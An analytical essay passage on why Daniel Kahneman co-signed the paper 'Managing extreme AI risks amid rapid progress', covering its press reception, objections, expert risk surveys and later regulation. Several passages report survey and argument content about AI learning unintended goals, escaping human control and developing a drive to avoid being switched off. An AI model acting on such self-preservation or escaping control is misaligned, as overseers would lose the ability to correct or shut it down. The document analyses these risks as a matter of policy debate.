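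But he didn't believe everything AI researchers told him. In 2017 he told the economists' conference that LeCun was probably wrong to think people would always prefer emotional contact with other people. In 2020 he named LeCun among the people whose expectations for AI were fairly realistic, and in 2023 LeCun was publicly dismissing fears of extinction. So Kahneman could not have settled the question by trusting the experts, because he would have had to decide which experts to trust. The comparison with climate change is also imperfect. He said that he trusted institutions and methods there, and climate science has decades of measurements behind it. The case that AI could cause extinction rested much more on argument, and the paper came from two dozen authors rather than an institution.

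All three readings are probably partly true. The most likely combination is that Kahneman already believed AI would surpass people and disrupt society, came to think this might happen sooner, and relied on his co-authors for the claims about unintended goals and extinction. This is an inference from what he had and hadn't said, and a single letter could prove it wrong.

The most useful evidence would be his correspondence with his co-authors and any comments he made on drafts. If he wrote that GPT-4 had changed his expectations, that would suggest he had changed his mind. Evidence that he was already worried before 2022 about losing control of AI, perhaps in a private letter to Harari or a recording of the 2020 panels, would suggest he hadn't. If he told the organisers that he couldn't judge the technical claims but trusted Bengio and Hinton, it would seem more likely that he signed out of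 deference to them.

By his own account, an explanation written after he signed would be worth less than any of these. He told Fridman that when people explain a belief, in most cases "the reasons have very little to do with why you believe" it, and are a story that comes to mind when someone asks.

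## How the paper and Kahneman's signature were received

Some journalists used Kahneman's name to show how distinguished the authors were, but none seems to have asked him why he signed. Critics of AI extinction warnings paid him even less attention, and most were not responding to this paper.

### Press coverage

Kahneman was most visible in a Reuters story on the day of the October release. In *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter*, Mukherjee (2023) listed him among the signatories and counted "a Nobel laureate" alongside three Turing Award winners. BusinessLIVE, a South African news site, put the Nobel laureate in its headline. That could only mean Kahneman, because Hinton did not win his Nobel Prize in Physics until a year later. In *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*, written for the Canadian business site The Logic, Hemmadi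 (2023) called Kahneman and Harari "celebrity scholars". This description was less flattering but more accurate than Oxford's later phrase about leading AI scientists.

Other journalists did not mention Kahneman. TIME quoted Bengio, Russell and the Berkeley roboticist Pieter Abbeel, and mentioned Harari. The Next Web's *‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top academics* (2023) named only Bengio and Hinton among the authors. When *Science* published the paper, Dazed magazine picked out Hinton, Bengio and Harari. Harari was a more obvious choice than Kahneman because he had already warned publicly about AI.

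Most of the October coverage called the paper an open letter. TIME did too, but later published a correction. In Kahneman's case, "letter" may give a more accurate impression of his role, as there is no evidence that he drafted any of the text.

Academics have cited the *Science* paper often for a four-page policy article. By May 2026, Scopus, a database of academic literature, listed 232 citations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites it, but Bengio, who co-wrote the paper, chaired that report, so this is hardly independent recognition. At least some economists overlooked the paper or did not count it as Kahneman's research. *Daniel Kahneman’s Underappreciated Last Published Paper* (2025) is about a different article, on income and happiness, which he wrote with Matthew Killingsworth and Barbara Mellers.

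### The authors' case and the objections

The supporters quoted in the University of Oxford's May 2024 press release were all co-authors. Russell called it "utterly reckless" to make AI systems more capable before understanding how to make them safe. Philip Torr, an Oxford engineer, said it was time to move from vague proposals to concrete commitments. The release also compared the US AI Safety Institute's budget of $10 million a year with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion, which is 670 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair because the FDA oversees several huge industries, but $10 million is very little for checking companies that spend more than that on a single model.

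The press release was more alarming than the paper. Bengio and colleagues wrote that unchecked AI progress "could culminate" in extinction, while the release described this as "a very real chance".

The authors also had different fears. Harari said that AI might endanger humanity's survival, while Torr named governments and companies using AI to control society as one of the biggest immediate risks. Abbeel had not signed the earlier open letters and told TIME that he preferred the cautiously optimistic tone of this one. The text was evidently broad enough for people who disagreed about the main danger, so it would also have suited Kahneman, whose recorded worries were about work and authority.

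Few detailed replies mention the paper by name. The closest is the objection that licensing would favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork. Bengio told TIME that this was a "completely false argument", because only companies building the largest and most capable models would need a licence. He thought the real danger was that companies would influence the legislation and weaken it. Russell called the idea that large companies wanted regulation to shut out small ones "utter nonsense on stilts". He pointed out that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies, and that tens of thousands of new cafes and restaurants still open every year.

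Bengio's answer is convincing for small companies today but less so for the future. At the rates of improvement the paper gives for chips and algorithms, the cost of achieving the same result falls by a factor of about 3.5 each year, so a model that costs $100 million to train would cost a little over $2 million three years later. If governments require a licence for any model above a fixed level of capability, the requirement will eventually apply to quite small companies. Licensing only the few most capable models at any time would avoid this, but a dangerous model would then stop needing a licence once better ones came out. Russell's comparison has a different weakness. A cafe owner knows how to meet the hygiene rules, but according to "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", nobody yet knows how to make advanced autonomous AI safe.

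Two more objections apply to AI extinction warnings in general, and their best-known versions are older than the paper. The first is that such warnings draw attention away from present harms. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the March 2023 pause letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". In an editorial that year, *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to the editorial by asking why we shouldn't care about both.

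Bengio and colleagues similarly write that addressing present and future harms is "not a question of either/or", because the two often have similar causes and solutions. Some of their proposals would address both. Whistleblower protection, incident reporting and legal liability would help people whom AI harms now, and the proposed one-third of research budgets would also pay for work on ethical use. But a regulator with a small staff must choose between, say, auditing hiring software and inspecting frontier models, and Bengio and colleagues want "the most pressing scrutiny" on the latter.

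The other general objection is that extinction is speculation. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), Field (2025) collected comments from AI experts who had each read a short text about AI. One expert's complaint about a different text would also apply to this paper: "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." The paper's argument that it is better to prepare too early than too late is a reasonable answer if the risk is at least a few percent, but much weaker if the risk is one in a million.

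### Whether AI experts agree

Most AI experts think catastrophic risks deserve attention, but they disagree widely about how large the risks are. The paper's "consensus" is therefore narrower than the word suggests. TIME accurately described it as the consensus view among AI policy researchers who were already concerned about extreme risks. The magazine also noted that the recommendations "do not break new ground" and closely matched the most popular policies in an expert survey from May 2023.

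Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. While 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 percent agreed that these risks "are generally overstated". If the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both, since the two figures add up to 120 percent. Someone can consistently take a danger seriously and think that others exaggerate it.

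The experts were also split on particular steps in the paper's argument. Fifty-one percent thought advanced AI systems would develop a drive to preserve themselves, and 35 percent thought people could always turn off a system that behaved badly. Safety researchers strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But the survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded it.

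Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the research on AI safety. Experts who were familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to avoid being switched off, were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. Concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

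A much larger survey by AI Impacts in 2023 reached 2,778 researchers. Jan Brauner, one of the paper's two apparent organisers, co-authored it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent to a question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A minority must therefore have given very high numbers.

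Low response rates make these surveys hard to interpret. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its survey, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so roughly one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" point of view. If many sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high. Self-selection can have a large effect. People who came to a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 percent on a similar question before the event started.

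A newer survey of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025 and described in Noetel (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, found more concern, although it measured something different. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's, which tends to bring the answers closer together. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. A catastrophe in this sense can fall far short of extinction, so the study supports the paper's urgency more than its claims about extinction.

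### How much Kahneman's signature should count

Kahneman had himself written about when to trust experts. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), he and Gary Klein, a psychologist known for studying how firefighters make decisions, tried to resolve a long disagreement over expert intuition, which Klein admired and Kahneman distrusted. They agreed that it deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens and the expert has had long practice with good feedback. Chess players and experienced firefighters meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman had felt sure which candidates would make good officers, but his predictions turned out to be almost worthless.

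By this standard, Kahneman's intuition about AI and extinction deserves very little weight. He had no practice at building AI systems, and nobody has had feedback on whether a warning of extinction was right.

The AI researchers do better on some questions because they can train a model and find out within weeks or even hours whether an idea worked. It therefore makes sense to trust Hinton's or Bengio's intuition about which method to try next. But they have had no more practice than Kahneman at predicting whether people will lose control of systems more capable than any that exist. Kahneman and Klein pointed out that many professionals have skill at some of their tasks and none at others, often without noticing where their skill ends.

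One way to test expert judgment about AI is to compare it with that of good forecasters. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament that brought together experts on various global dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. When the organisers later checked some of the predictions about AI progress up to 2025, both groups had underestimated it, the superforecasters by more. This favours the AI experts' judgment on the pace of progress, the part of the question for which results were available.

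Kahneman's conditions for trusting expert intuition don't apply to arguments, which readers can check. The paper's claim that AI systems can learn unintended goals rests on experiments, and it would be just as strong if the authors were unknown. Their reputations matter most for the claim that losing control of AI could lead to extinction, where there is the least evidence to check and Kahneman's standard gives the least reason to trust their judgment.

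The 24 names also do not amount to 24 separate opinions. In *Noise*, Kahneman and his co-authors recommended averaging several people's judgments, but only if each person judges independently. Averaging 24 independent estimates reduces noise to about a fifth of its original level, but if the estimates have a correlation of 0.5, noise only falls to about 72 percent. Averaging also does not reduce a bias that everyone shares. People who accept a common text after discussing it are probably far from independent, especially if some rely on others in the group.

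Kahneman's name arguably deserves more weight than this, because half of the paper is about institutions, which he could judge without technical knowledge of AI. Bengio and colleagues warn of "corner-cutting driven by competition and overconfidence", and few people knew more about overconfidence than he did. His work with insurance underwriters had shown how badly executives can misjudge the quality of their own company's decisions, which makes outside auditors look sensible. If-then commitments also make psychological sense, since a company that decides in advance when to stop is less able to talk itself out of stopping when a valuable product is almost ready.

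The weakness of this case is that research on human error gives reasons to doubt the paper as well as the companies. Kahneman and Tversky had found that vivid stories make dangers seem more likely, and a machine taking over the world is a very vivid story. We can know that people misjudge unfamiliar risks without knowing whether they are judging this one too high or too low. His signature therefore gives some support to outside checks on AI companies but is very weak evidence that AI could cause extinction. Even the support for outside checks depends on assuming that he had considered them, since he never explained in public which of the proposals he had thought about.

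### What became of the proposals

On 21 May 2024, the day after *Science* published the paper, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made if-then commitments by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. They promised to define in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Given the timing, the paper can hardly have caused this, and the promises were voluntary. The European Union now has powers that companies can't opt out of. According to an August 2026 report in The Next Web, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are still weaker than the licensing described in the paper, because companies don't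 need permission before they train a model.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that overlaps heavily with the paper. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", which is close to the objection Bengio dismissed in 2023. The one-third budget demand has had the least visible effect, although it was already a compromise. Hemmadi noted that Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one. No large AI company or public funder is known to have adopted the one-third demand, and companies generally don't publish the figures outsiders would need to check how close they are.
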